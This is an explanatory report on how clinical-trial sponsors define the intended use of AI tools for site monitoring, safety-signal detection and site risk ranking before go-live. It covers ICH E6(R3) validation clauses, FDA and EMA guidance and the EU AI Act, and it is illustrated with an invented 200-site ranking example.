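# Defining the intended use of AI tools in clinical trials before go-live: sponsor oversight under ICH E6(R3)

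## Sponsors, good clinical practice and three kinds of AI tool

Clinical trials test medicines on volunteers, under a written plan (the protocol), to find out whether they work and what harm they do. A large Phase 3 trial, the late stage that usually decides whether regulators approve a drug, can run at about two hundred hospitals and clinics at once, and the company behind it follows most of them through the data they send in. Companies have run statistical software on those data for years, and they now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out odd patterns, spot possible side effects and decide which hospitals need attention first. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, point out that such tools can influence a trial without appearing in its protocol as something under study. Somebody therefore has to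 write down the tool's intended use, which states what the tool is for, who uses it, on what data, for which decisions, and what it must not be used for. This should be done before go-live, the point at which the tool's output may first influence the conduct of a real trial.

Good clinical practice (GCP) is the international standard for running clinical trials, meant to protect participants and keep results reliable. Its current text is ICH E6(R3), the third revision of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and the drug industry agree common rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s consolidated version, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), contains a set of principles, an Annex 1 on applying them, and an Annex 2 on matters such as remote data collection and the use of routine health records. In the European Union, the principles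 and Annex 1 took effect on 23 July 2025, and Annex 2 takes effect on 15 January 2027.

### Who does what in a trial

The sponsor is the person or organisation, usually a drug company, that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the trial. Each site has an investigator who is responsible for conducting the trial there, and a physician among the investigators makes the medical decisions about participants. The investigator immediately reports serious adverse events (grave medical events, whatever their cause) to the sponsor and gives an opinion on whether the drug caused them. The sponsor pools these reports across sites and continually reviews the drug's safety.

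Two bodies outside this chain also review the trial. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve the protocol and consent materials before anyone enrols, and then reviews the trial periodically. Only members who are independent of both the sponsor and the investigator may vote. The sponsor may also set up an independent data monitoring committee, which examines safety and efficacy data as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the decision.

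Monitors check on the sponsor's behalf that sites protect participants, follow the protocol and report accurate data. They cannot take part in the clinical conduct of the trial at a site they monitor. Sponsors give much of this work to service providers: contract research organisations (CROs), which run trials for hire, and software vendors. Under E6(R3) a sponsor may hand over any or all of its activities, but EMA's text leaves the ultimate responsibility with the sponsor, including for an AI tool it buys. No one can delegate a task to the software itself. Wójcik and colleagues explain that the delegation log, the site's list of who may do what, is for people, who may then use an AI system in their work.

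### From checking everything to checking where the risk is

For decades, monitors visited each trial site to compare the reported data with the original medical records, line by line (source data verification), and to read the records for missed events or protocol breaches (source data review). Full checking is expensive, and Stansbury, Barnes and colleagues (2022) argue in *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* that it typically turns up few errors that matter to data quality or patient safety. A monitor who sees only one site's files also cannot tell if its blood pressure readings vary far less than those at other sites.

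Risk-based monitoring concentrates effort on the data and processes that matter most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EMA both recommended the wider approach, risk-based quality management, in 2013, followed by the ICH guideline in 2016 and China's regulator in 2020, according to *Real-Time, Risk-Based Clinical Trial Quality Management in China*. Two techniques from this approach, key risk indicators and centralised monitoring, matter most for AI. A key risk indicator is a measure tracked for each site, such as the rate of reported adverse events, that triggers review when it passes a threshold. Centralised monitoring is the review of accumulating trial data away from the sites, to find sites or patterns that need attention. Under E6(R3), it can supplement site visits, reduce them or be used alone, and it can help sponsors choose which sites to visit.

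Uptake of risk-based monitoring was slow until the pandemic. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations (ACRO), a trade body for CROs, surveyed its members on 6,513 trials ongoing at the end of 2019. Barnes, Stansbury and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, reported that 47% of these trials used at least one of eight risk-based components, and fewer than 20% used centralised monitoring. When the pandemic stopped travel, remote visits in one company's roughly 1,200 trials rose from 18% of monitoring visits in February 2020 to 93% in April, while the monthly count of protocol deviations unrelated to COVID stayed about level. Stansbury and colleagues found that by the end of 2020 the share of trials with at least one component had reached 77%, though a trial could be counted for a risk assessment alone, and only 16% used centralised monitoring.

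The latest figure needs the same caution. ACRO's *RBQM Survey Summary Report*, with 2025 data from eight CROs and 4,296 studies, found that 90% of studies used at least one RBQM component. Roughly half of new studies used centralised monitoring, and a similar share used key risk indicators. The previous year's figure, in ACRO's *RBQM Landscape Summary Report* (2025), was 96%. The drop may not mean that use has fallen, because a different set of companies reported and ACRO has been moving its survey from ongoing trials to new ones. Both reports give 53% as the starting point in 2019, but in the published paper 53% is the share of trials with no component, so 47% is the safer baseline.

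Many large trials still use older monitoring methods alongside newer ones. According to ACRO, among studies with more than 1,000 participants that started in 2024, 82% had full source data review and 30% had full source data verification.

CROs see only the work that sponsors outsource. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Risk-Based Quality Management Adoption in Clinical Trials*, Dirks, Florez and colleagues (2024) surveyed companies directly from late 2022 to early 2023, with funding from the monitoring-software vendor CluePoints and the consultancy PwC. The 206 respondents estimated that they used risk-based components in 57% of trials on average, key risk indicators in 63% and statistical data monitoring in 49%. A newer survey from the same Tufts University centre found partial or full adoption at 75% of large sponsors and 51% of small ones. Beth Harper of Tufts told Proch (2026), in *The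 Latest On RBM Uptake*, that monitors now visit the sites their companies rate as high-risk more often, and stay two days instead of one. But the survey did not define "high-risk". Some companies judge it by protocol deviations, others by screening failures or data anomalies, and some use an algorithm. Companies therefore already use site risk ratings to decide where monitors go, but have no shared definition of what those ratings measure.

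### Three kinds of tool

| Kind | Input | Processing | Output | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | Accumulating data from all sites: measurements, dates, event counts | Comparison of each site or participant with the rest | Flagged sites, participants or values | Central monitor, data manager, statistician |
| Signal-detection tools | Adverse event reports, laboratory results, free text | Comparison of event rates between treatment groups or with an expected rate; extraction of events from text | Events with a possible link to the treatment | Safety physician, data monitoring committee |
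| Risk-ranking tools | Site history, key risk indicators, quality findings; or patient records | Combination of many indicators into one score | An ordered list of sites or people | Central monitor, quality lead, recruitment staff |

Monitoring tools rest on the idea that sites following one protocol should produce broadly similar data. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, reviewed 24 papers on the methods. Statisticians compare averages between sites, look for measurements that vary too little (a possible mark of invention), and check whether some final digits turn up too often. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the site were no different from the others. With many tests per site nobody can read them all, so one method merges them into a single data inconsistency score. In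 simplified form, for site *i*:

DISᵢ = exp( Σⱼ wⱼ log pᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ )

Here pᵢⱼ is the site's p-value on test *j* and wⱼ is a weight that reflects how the tests correlate. The result is a weighted geometric mean, and a lower value marks a more unusual site. Merging the p-values hides whether a site is very unusual on one test or mildly unusual on all of them. In a hypothetical example with three equally weighted tests, a site with p-values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 scores 0.063, and so does a site with 0.063 on all three. A monitor would want to ask these two sites different questions but cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

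Missing data can itself be an anomaly. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a model by Barmaz and Ménard that uses adverse event data to assess sites. It estimates each site's rate of adverse event reporting so that quality staff can find sites that report too little.

Signal detection tools look for safety signals about the drug, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a treatment and a harm and that deserves investigation. De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* that the main difficulty is the number of possible harms, most of which nobody named in advance. Testing 300 types of event at the usual 5% level will produce about 15 false alarms for a harmless drug. The methods they reviewed use the fact that adverse events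 fall into related groups, so evidence on one event can inform the estimates for others in its group. Other tools extract adverse events from written reports. Much of the evidence for those tools comes from drugs already on the market, and Wójcik and colleagues would limit them to sorting cases for a physician to review. Regulators may soon see safety signals earlier. In April 2026 the FDA announced pilot trials with AstraZeneca and Amgen in which its scientists can view safety signals and endpoints as the trial runs.

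Risk-ranking tools put sites or people in order. Before a trial starts, they may rank sites by expected recruitment, as the model in *Enhancing site selection strategies in clinical trial recruitment using real-world data modeling* does. Patient-matching tools rank people by how well they fit a trial. During a trial, the tools usually rank by risk, which can mean several things. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence applications in clinical trial risk assessment* distinguishes danger to participants, the chance that the treatment fails to work, and problems in running the trial. A risk score needs a label that identifies which of these it estimates.

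Even with the label settled, the indicators can be misleading. *Harnessing the Power of Quality Assurance Data* describes models of quality risk at the drug company Roche, whose quality leads see the results on a dashboard next to their existing risk assessments. In the model for problems affecting the primary endpoint, the trial's main measure of success, sites with many screening failures or fast enrolment had lower risk, although Harper lists both among the warning signs that companies use. Local circumstances may explain the difference, and the Roche team regarded most of its indicators as stand-ins that did not reveal the root cause. A sponsor that borrows another company's indicators could send its monitors to the wrong sites.

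### Rules, trained models, language models and agents

The three kinds describe the job. The technology underneath is a separate matter, and it determines how the tool goes wrong.

A fixed statistical rule, such as a threshold on a key risk indicator, always gives the same answer on the same data, and a statistician can check it by hand. It misses problems it was not written to detect. It also raises false alarms at a predictable rate. One test at the 5% level across 200 sites with no real problems will flag about ten of them.

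Developers build a trained model by fitting it to past cases, such as earlier trials in which auditors did or did not find serious problems. The model can combine weak clues that no single threshold would catch. But it also reflects the peculiarities of those trials, including where the auditors chose to look. Its accuracy can fall when the disease, the countries or the data systems change, and users may see no sign of this on the screen.

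Language models generate text, so they can summarise a monitoring report or turn eligibility criteria into a database query. Their characteristic error is a fluent statement that is false or incomplete. Wójcik and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a coordinator has a public chatbot summarise a patient's record for a screening note. The summary is plausible but leaves out an exclusion criterion. Checking the summary against the source uses up part of the time saved.

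An agent carries out tasks in several steps and may open systems, draft documents or send messages along the way. Medable's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Clinical Monitoring And The CRA Role Again* (2026), a vendor's own account, lists data surveillance, signal detection, issue triage and visit preparation among the tasks. Drug Discovery and Development reported in August 2026 that Medable's agent helps monitors with data scattered across more than a dozen systems. Tufts researchers modelled that agent in a cancer drug programme and put the net benefit at up to $565 million for a treatment with 50 active uses, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). This financial projection does not show how many troubled sites the agent would find. An agent with permission to act may also send a mistaken query or move a visit before anybody reviews the decision, whereas a wrong flag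 from a ranking tool stays on a screen until somebody reads it.

Products mix these technologies, and each part needs its own checks. For example, an agent may use a language model to read site correspondence, a trained model to score the site, and a fixed threshold to trigger alerts.

### One score, three uses

In this invented example, a tool ranks the 200 sites of a Phase 3 trial each week by the likelihood of a serious data or conduct problem, and a central monitor reviews the ranking. Ten sites have such a problem. In tests, the tool placed eight of the ten in its top 20 and five in its top 10. This week, one site ranks twelfth.

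Suppose the monitor phones the 20 top-ranked sites and eight have a real problem, whereas 20 sites picked at random would include one on average. The other twelve calls take some time and may lose some goodwill. For this use, the sponsor needs evidence that the ranking finds problem sites better than chance, or better than the current method, by enough to justify the effort.

Now suppose the sponsor keeps site visits for the top ten and cancels the rest. The twelfth site loses its visit, and so do five of the ten sites in trouble. The tool has not changed, but the sponsor now needs to know how many troubled sites rank outside the top ten and what other checks would catch them. Visits also cover things that may barely show up in the central data, such as whether staff store the drug correctly or obtained consent before a participant joined.

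A statistician might go further and propose dropping the top 20 sites from the analysis. Twelve of them have no serious problem, so this would discard sound data. If the ranking uses adverse event counts, the exclusions could also distort the comparison of harms that the trial is meant to make. A more accurate ranking would not fix this, because a rank only indicates how likely a site is to have a serious problem. Excluding a site requires findings about that site, from its source records or an audit, under a rule that the sponsor fixed before anyone saw results by treatment group.

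The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2026) published a brief from a think tank meeting that sorts AI uses in a similar way. Tools that inform trial operations need focused validation of the elements critical to quality, which are those whose failure would endanger participants or make the results unreliable. Tools that directly affect endpoints or causal inference need rigorous analytic and clinical validation. Dropping a site's data falls in the second group. The phone call and the cancelled visit both count as operations, but a missed site would do little harm in the first case and could leave participants at risk in the second, so the sponsor has to write down the decision as well as its tier.

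## What the rules ask for before a system is used

The clauses of ICH E6(R3) on computerised systems apply to an AI tool that ranks trial sites, as do those on oversight, monitoring and records. The guideline is intended to be "media neutral" so that it suits different technologies, and it has no rules specific to AI. The terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm" do not appear in the 80 pages of EMA's consolidated text of July 2026. The closest wording is "centralised data analytics", in the part on monitoring, and "automated data entry checks", in the part on validation.

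### Legal status and dates

Nearly every provision of E6(R3) uses the word "should". Sponsors may depart from the annexes if they can justify their approach and it achieves the purpose of the principles. In the EU, the guideline has more weight than this wording suggests, because the Clinical Trials Regulation obliges sponsors to take appropriate account of ICH's guidelines on good clinical practice. In the United States, the FDA published the Principles and Annex 1 in September 2025 as guidance, which creates no legal duty of its own. The binding duties there come from the investigational drug regulations, which require sponsors to monitor their trials properly.

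ICH's members endorsed Annex 2 on 3 June 2026, and EMA's committee for human medicines adopted it on 25 June. The start dates given earlier (July 2025 for the Principles and Annex 1, January 2027 for Annex 2) apply only in the EU. Elsewhere, an ICH text takes effect when the local regulator adopts it, so a sponsor with sites in the US or UK has to follow notices from the FDA or the MHRA, the UK regulator.

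Annex 2 changes little for a tool that reads only data collected for the trial. If a tool uses outside data, such as health records, registries or insurance claims, the sponsor should check that they are reliable (accurate, complete and traceable) and relevant (they contain the elements needed to answer the research question). The annex lists timing as one of the difficulties. In routine care, doctors order a blood test when the patient seems to need one, not on a day fixed by a protocol. A tool that compares sites by the timing of their tests could therefore flag a hospital that supplies routine-care data, although its staff have done nothing wrong.

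### Oversight, agreements and risk

Under clause 3.9.4 of EMA's text, the sponsor should assess each trial-related decision for its effect on participants' rights, safety and well-being and on the reliability of the results, and manage the associated risks. In the invented trial with 200 sites, phoning the top 20 and cancelling visits to the rest are separate decisions, and each needs its own assessment even though both are based on the same list. Under clause 3.9.6, the sponsor should also escalate and follow up issues in time. If the tool moves a site to the top of the list on Monday and nobody opens the list for two weeks, the sponsor has not done this, even if the ranking was accurate.

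The clauses on agreements (3.6) matter because most sponsors buy these tools. Any activity that the contract does not specifically transfer stays with the sponsor (3.6.4). For example, if the contract covers only supplying and hosting the software, the sponsor has to check the ranking after a laboratory changes its data format. The sponsor should also have access to the vendor's procedures and performance figures (3.6.8), and should oversee important work that the vendor passes to subcontractors (3.6.9). A subcontractor may be the company whose language model runs inside the product. A vendor need not have designed its quality processes for clinical trials, as long as they are fit for purpose in the trial (3.6.10).

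Risk management (3.10.1) starts before the trial and continues throughout it. The sponsor should identify risks to the critical-to-quality factors, including risks from computerised systems and the work of service providers (3.10.1.1). For each risk, the sponsor should consider how likely the harm is, how easy it would be to detect, and how much it would affect participants or results (3.10.1.2).

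Detection is difficult for a ranking tool because the problems it misses are harder to notice than its false alarms. If the tool wrongly flags a good site, the monitor finds out on the first phone call, but if it ranks a troubled site 150th, no one notices at the time, and the error may surface months later in an audit or never. A sponsor that counts only false alarms will therefore overestimate how well its tool works. To find the misses, the sponsor has to check some sites that the tool ranked low.

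For important risks, the sponsor should, where relevant, set acceptable ranges in advance and investigate when the trial goes outside them (3.10.1.3). In E6(R3) these ranges are trial-level limits, such as a ceiling on missing endpoint data, but a sponsor could set similar limits for a tool. It might decide beforehand how many serious problems may turn up at low-ranked sites before it suspends the ranking. The sponsor should also tell the people who have to act on a risk or are affected by it (3.10.1.4), which here includes the central monitor and the staff who plan the visits. It should review periodically whether its controls still work (3.10.1.5), and describe important quality issues and their remedies in the clinical trial report (3.10.1.6), which regulators read when they assess the drug. Those issues could include a serious failure of the tool.

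### Monitoring from a distance

EMA's text defines centralised monitoring as a timely evaluation of accumulated data by "the sponsor's qualified and trained persons", such as medical monitors, data scientists and biostatisticians (3.11.4.2). A weekly ranking that nobody evaluates does not meet this definition, nor does software that turns the ranking directly into a visit schedule. The clause does not specify how much these persons must do, so a monitor who spends thirty seconds approving the list each week would satisfy its wording, though not its purpose.

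The sponsor may use central review to reduce the number of site visits, but the monitoring tasks remain. These generally include confirming that participants gave consent before they joined (3.11.4.5.2), that the site stores the drug under acceptable conditions (3.11.4.5.3) and that the investigator enrols only eligible people (3.11.4.5.4). If the ranking leads to fewer visits, the sponsor needs another way to check what the central data barely cover, such as reviewing consent forms and temperature logs remotely.

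The tool also belongs in the monitoring plan. Under clause 3.11.4.3, the plan should describe the monitoring methods and tools and give the rationale for using them, with a focus on what is critical to quality. "The sponsor will use AI-supported risk ranking" names a tool but gives no rationale. Monitors also need to know which problems the ranking is meant to find and what happens at sites where it finds none.

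Centralised monitoring reports should summarise what the monitor reviewed, the significant findings, the conclusions and the actions needed (3.11.4.6). For findings that need escalation, the sponsor decides on the action and records the decision and the outcome. Saving each week's ranked list preserves only the input to this process. An inspector who asks why site 112 received no visit in March will want to see what the monitor concluded about the site and the reasons.

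### Data, records and blinding

Under clause 3.16.1(x), the sponsor should keep a record of the important computerised systems in the trial. The record covers each system's use, functions, interfaces and validation status, who is responsible for managing it, and how the sponsor controls access. EMA's text does not define "important". A sponsor might leave out a tool whose ranking only suggests whom to phone, but leaving it out is hard to defend once the ranking determines where monitors go.

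Under clause 3.16.2(b), on statistics, the sponsor should apply documented quality control to statistical programming and data analysis. The examples include "statistical or centralised monitoring", along with sample size calculations and the outputs for the trial report. The code that merges the sites' data and computes the score therefore needs quality control too, even if none of its output reaches the final analysis. Under 3.16.2(c), data transformations and derivations should also be traceable. If the tool gives site 112 a score of 0.83, somebody should be able to find the data, processing steps and software version behind it. The sponsor can trace the inputs and reproduce the score even if nobody can explain how a trained model combined hundreds of clues to produce it.

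The sponsor should set in advance the criteria for excluding data and document the reason for each exclusion (3.16.2(d)).

In a blinded trial, some or all of the people involved do not know who receives which treatment. AI tools can accidentally reveal this. Suppose a drug raises a liver enzyme in most people who take it, and an anomaly tool flags participants with raised values. A monitor who sees the flags can guess who is on the drug, and may then talk to the site differently. Under clause 4.1.2, sponsor staff who deal with site staff should not have access to unblinding information unless the trial's design justifies it, and under clause 4.1.4 the risk assessment should cover the potential for unblinding. The sponsor has to check what the tool displays as well as its input data, because a score can reveal treatment even if the treatment codes never enter the system.

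Appendix C lists the essential records, which allow others to judge how the sponsor and investigators ran the trial. The list includes the monitoring plan. It also includes validation documents for trial-specific systems and indicates that these should generally exist before the trial starts. If the sponsor uses a system across many trials, it may keep the validation records outside the trial's own files (C.2.12). Records should include a version identifier where appropriate, and the approvers' signatures and dates where necessary (C.2.1). Identifying the version matters for a tool that changes during the trial, because a validation report for version 2 is little help in judging a ranking that version 3 produced.

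### Clause 4.3 on computerised systems

Under the opening provision of E6(R3)'s section on computerised systems, whoever is responsible for a system should make sure that the people developing it on their behalf know its intended purpose and the applicable regulatory requirements. This matters for testing, because a vendor that believes its ranking of trial sites will be used to prompt phone calls has no reason to test how many troubled sites are ranked near the bottom. The provision is the closest E6(R3) comes to requiring a written statement of intended use.

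The table applies the shorter clauses of 4.3 to the invented ranking tool, for which the sponsor is the responsible party.

| Clause | What the sponsor should do | For the weekly ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.1 Procedures | Document how staff use systems for essential data activities | Write down who opens the list, by which day, and what they record |
| 4.3.2 Training | Train the people who use the system | Teach monitors what the score estimates, and that a low rank does not clear a site |
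| 4.3.3 Security | Control access, prevent and detect breaches, back up data and test these measures periodically | Include the vendor's servers and any outside AI service that receives trial data |
| 4.3.6 System failure | Prepare for the loss of data essential to safety, trial decisions or outcomes | Decide how to plan visits in a week without a ranking, for example from key risk indicators |
| 4.3.7 Technical support | Log problems, review them for repeats and fix the critical ones promptly | Give monitors a way to report odd rankings, and have somebody read the reports together |
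| 4.3.8 User management | Match access to duties, organisation and blinding, and withdraw it when the need ends | Keep blinded monitors away from revealing outputs, and close vendor accounts when the work ends |

Several of these seemingly routine clauses require more work when the system is an AI tool. A conventional database usually shows an error message when it fails, but a ranking tool that receives only half of its data may still produce a complete list of 200 sites. Nobody will then invoke the contingency plan, because nothing appears to have failed. The sponsor therefore needs to check the inputs before the monitor opens the list, for example by counting the sites and records that arrived that week.

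### Validation before use

Under clause 4.3.4(c) of ICH E6(R3), sponsors should validate systems appropriately before use. The rest of 4.3.4 describes what validation involves. How much a system needs depends on a risk assessment that considers its intended use, the importance of its data, and its potential to affect participants or the reliability of the results (4.3.4(a)). A sponsor cannot make this assessment until it has settled the intended use, so the written statement of intended use has to come first.

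Under 4.3.4(b), validation should show two things: that the system meets the requirements set for it, including complete, accurate and reliable data handling, and that it performs well enough for the job it is meant to do. Ordinary software that meets the first condition usually meets the second. For example, a program meant to add up adverse events by site serves its purpose if it adds them up correctly. A trained model, however, may calculate every score exactly as its developers designed it to and still rank troubled sites no better than chance. Test scripts that confirm the calculations, the screens and the log-in will not reveal this, so the sponsor also needs evidence from cases in which it knows which sites had serious problems.

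EMA's text gives no figures for how many troubled sites a tool must find, how many false alarms are tolerable or how many past trials make a fair test. The sponsor sets these limits and must be able to defend them.

Under 4.3.4(e), validation should cover standard functions, protocol-specific settings and adaptations, and the interfaces between systems. Interfaces need special care with AI tools. For example, laboratories report blood glucose in mg/dL or mmol/L, and the number in mg/dL is about 18 times the number in mmol/L. If a laboratory switches units and the transfer program does not convert them, the tool will report a large anomaly at every site the laboratory serves. The vendor's testing cannot catch this fault because the connection exists only in this trial.

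Clause 4.3.4(h) describes the usual method of defining requirements, testing against them and keeping the documents, especially for critical functions such as randomisation, dosing and the collection of endpoint data. Site ranking is not among these examples, which gives a sponsor some grounds for lighter testing when the ranking only prompts phone calls, but the list is not exhaustive. The validation effort depends on the possible effect on participants and results, so a ranking that removes visits needs more testing than one that only prompts calls.

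The sponsor should also ensure that systems developed by other parties, including purchased tools, are validated as fit for use in the trial, and that the documentation is maintained and retained (4.3.4(g)). It may use a system with unresolved issues if it can justify them and, where relevant, reduces the risks before or during use (4.3.4(i)). For example, if testing shows the ranking to be unreliable for sites with fewer than five participants, the sponsor could leave those sites out of the ranking and keep their usual visits. Ranking them anyway and relying on monitors to remember the problem would not be reasonable.

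The sponsor remains responsible for the system's validation status throughout its life. It should validate changes according to their risk, and consider both the data already collected and the new data (4.3.4(c)). For a retrained model, the sponsor can reasonably do this by running earlier weeks' data through the new version and checking which sites' results change. The guideline's glossary describes validation as establishing that a system can consistently meet its specified requirements until it goes out of service. This is hard to establish for a model that relearns from each week's data, because the tested version is replaced a week later. Keeping the model unchanged between planned updates avoids this problem.

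### What "system release" covers

Under clause 4.3.5, "System release", sponsors should activate trial-specific systems for a site only after that site has all the approvals it needs for the trial, such as the ethics committee's. The clause also applies to updates that follow from a protocol amendment. Despite its title, it is not a final quality check or the source of the go-live decision. An untested tool could satisfy 4.3.5 completely, but 4.3.4(c) would rule it out.

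Section 4.3.5 has little direct effect on a ranking that only the sponsor's staff see. It matters more if the tool sends automated queries to sites or gives them a dashboard. It also has an indirect effect, because approvals for an amendment arrive at different times in different countries, so for some weeks part of the trial follows the new protocol and part follows the old one. If the amendment drops a blood test, the sites that have already switched will report fewer results than the others. A tool that has no record of each site's protocol version may treat this as missing data.

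### Whether the FDA's AI draft covers a tool that moves site visits

The closest American document is FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its seven steps begin with the question the model addresses and its context of use, continue with the risk of relying on the model, and end with a judgement on whether the model is adequate. Whether a sponsor should follow these steps for a site-ranking tool depends on how two passages are read together.

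One passage excludes AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting submissions. The exclusion applies only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The other passage, a footnote, defines regulatory decision-making to include both the FDA's own determinations and actions that sponsors take in conformance with the agency's regulatory authority. One example is an investigational new drug application, the filing that allows a company to test a drug in people.

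If the sponsor of the invented trial uses the ranking to move monitoring visits from low-ranked sites to high-ranked ones, there is a reasonable case that the draft does not apply. Monitors' time is a resource, and the draft lists resource allocation among the uses it excludes. The ranking never enters the marketing application, and no FDA reviewer relies on it to judge the drug. A broad reading of the footnote would also leave the exclusion with almost nothing to cover, because almost everything a sponsor does in an American drug trial falls under the rules for investigational drugs.

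The opposing argument rests on the condition. With the earlier figures, a sponsor that keeps visits for the top ten sites and cancels the rest leaves five of the ten troubled sites unvisited. If staff at one of those five enrol ineligible people, participants may be harmed and the results become less reliable. The investigational drug regulations also require the sponsor to monitor the trial, so monitoring clearly fits the footnote. The draft's own clinical example also involves reduced oversight, since participants whom a model rates as low-risk go home after dosing, whereas earlier trials kept everyone under observation for 24 hours.

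The example is only a partial match, because a cancelled site visit affects individual patients less directly than a missed night in hospital. But the exclusion depends on whether the use affects safety or reliability, and indirect effects count. The argument for applying the draft is therefore stronger than the argument against it when a tool removes checks. A tool that only adds phone calls leaves the existing protection in place and almost certainly falls outside the draft. Sponsors can also affect whether the draft applies by how they use the tool. If every site keeps enough visits to catch serious problems, and the ranking only distributes extra visits, the claim of operational efficiency becomes much more plausible.

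A sponsor that is still unsure whether the draft applies can ask FDA, which encourages early contact on this question. Following the draft unnecessarily creates some extra paperwork, but wrongly assuming that it does not apply could leave the sponsor without evidence for a decision that affected participants.

Software that looks for safety signals in trial data is easier to place, because it produces information about the drug's safety, the draft's central subject. An anomaly tool is also easier to place if its flags lead to corrections or exclusions in the data the company will analyse, because these can affect the reliability of the results.

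FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's web page on the subject, still describes the document as a draft, almost two years after it was published. According to the page, the agency drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. A ranking tool that a sponsor runs internally may never appear in a submission, which could be one reason why the draft contains so little guidance on such tools.

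A more relevant document may follow. In *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, Eglovitch (2026) reported in July that the FDA's drug centre had added a supplement on computer software assurance for AI-based systems to its plans for the year. Software assurance is the FDA's name for a risk-based way of establishing that software is fit for its use. The supplement would cover clinical investigations as well as manufacturing, but it is one of 85 planned documents, and the centre does not have to follow the list.

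Staff changes make the timing harder to predict. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) described the departures of the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, listed in the 2025 draft as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work.

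The final guidance may be published under a new title. Since November 2026, the FDA has used "super intelligence", or SI, for what it formerly called artificial intelligence, under Executive Order 14434 (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward* reported that the change extends to policy documents. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than people, but at the FDA it now includes a modest statistical model that sorts 200 hospitals. A sponsor writing for readers in several countries should explain which meaning it intends.

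### European guidance and the AI Act

Besides E6(R3), the most directly useful document in Europe is EMA's guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials, which took effect in September 2023. Its scope includes software for central monitoring, and it names AI for tasks such as recruitment, eligibility checks, medical coding and data queries. It covers user requirements, testing and audit trails (automatic logs of who changed what and when) in much more detail than clause 4.3. It predates E6(R3), so it refers to the previous version of good clinical practice. It contains little that is specific to trained models, and a sponsor could meet all of its requirements and still lack evidence that the ranking finds troubled sites.

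EMA's reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines, adopted in September 2024, deals with the models themselves, from drug discovery to the period after approval. It sets out the agency's thinking and is not binding. The paper ties the level of scrutiny to the risk to patients and the impact on regulatory decisions. Both are low for a ranking that prompts phone calls. EMA advises companies to consult regulators early about uses where the risk or impact is high, such as a model that influences treatment or the primary analysis.

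In January 2026, EMA and the FDA also jointly issued ten guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development, which the FDA says companies "can consider". They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach, good documentation of data, and management of the model over its whole life. A sponsor running a trial in both the EU and the US can use them as a shared vocabulary. They contain no thresholds and do not establish whether a particular tool falls within the FDA's draft.

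More concrete rules exist in draft for drug manufacturing. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, the standard for making medicines. The draft calls for a description of the model's intended use, acceptance criteria fixed before testing, and test data that the developers did not use for training. For critical applications it allows only models that stop learning once in use and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes generative AI such as language models. Annex 22 covers manufacturing, so an inspector has no basis for applying it to a trial. Its detail is still useful to sponsors, because a quality department that already knows these requirements from manufacturing can adapt them for a site-ranking tool.

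Unlike this guidance, the EU AI Act is binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are mainly AI in products that already need third-party safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. Ranking trial sites by data quality is not on that list. The sponsor should recheck this if the tool scores individuals, because the list includes AI that evaluates people's performance at work, and a ranking of named coordinators or monitors could come close to that. The Act also exempts AI that serves only scientific research and development, but it is uncertain whether this exemption covers a commercial monitoring product, since the vendor built it to sell as a management tool. The sponsor should also check the timetable, because the Commission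 proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

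## Writing the statement of intended use

ICH E6(R3) makes the depth of validation depend on a system's intended use, but it provides no form for recording that use, so each sponsor has to design its own. Sponsors can take most of the parts from the first two steps of the FDA's draft guidance on AI and from VITAL, a 2026 framework for validating AI agents. The finished statement can fit on two pages, and a central monitor should be able to understand it without help from a data scientist.

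### The question and the model's part in answering it

Step 1 of the FDA draft is to define the question of interest, meaning the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. In the agency's clinical example, a hypothetical Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. Earlier trials showed that some participants had a low risk of it, and the sponsor of a new trial wants a model to identify such people so that they can go home instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The question of interest is which participants count as low-risk and "do not need inpatient monitoring after dosing".

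The question needs to mention inpatient monitoring because that is the decision to be made. A model could answer "Who is at low risk?" with a list of probabilities, and nobody would know what to do next. Including the decision also makes it clear that the most harmful error would be sending home a participant who then has the reaction there.

Step 2 defines the context of use, which consists of the model's role and scope. The role is what the model does. For Drug A, the model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and sorts participants into low-risk and high-risk groups. The scope is how much the answer to the question depends on the model's output. Drug A's sponsor proposes that the model alone determine who stays and who goes home. The FDA also expects the sponsor to state whether other information, such as animal or clinical studies, will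 help answer the question.

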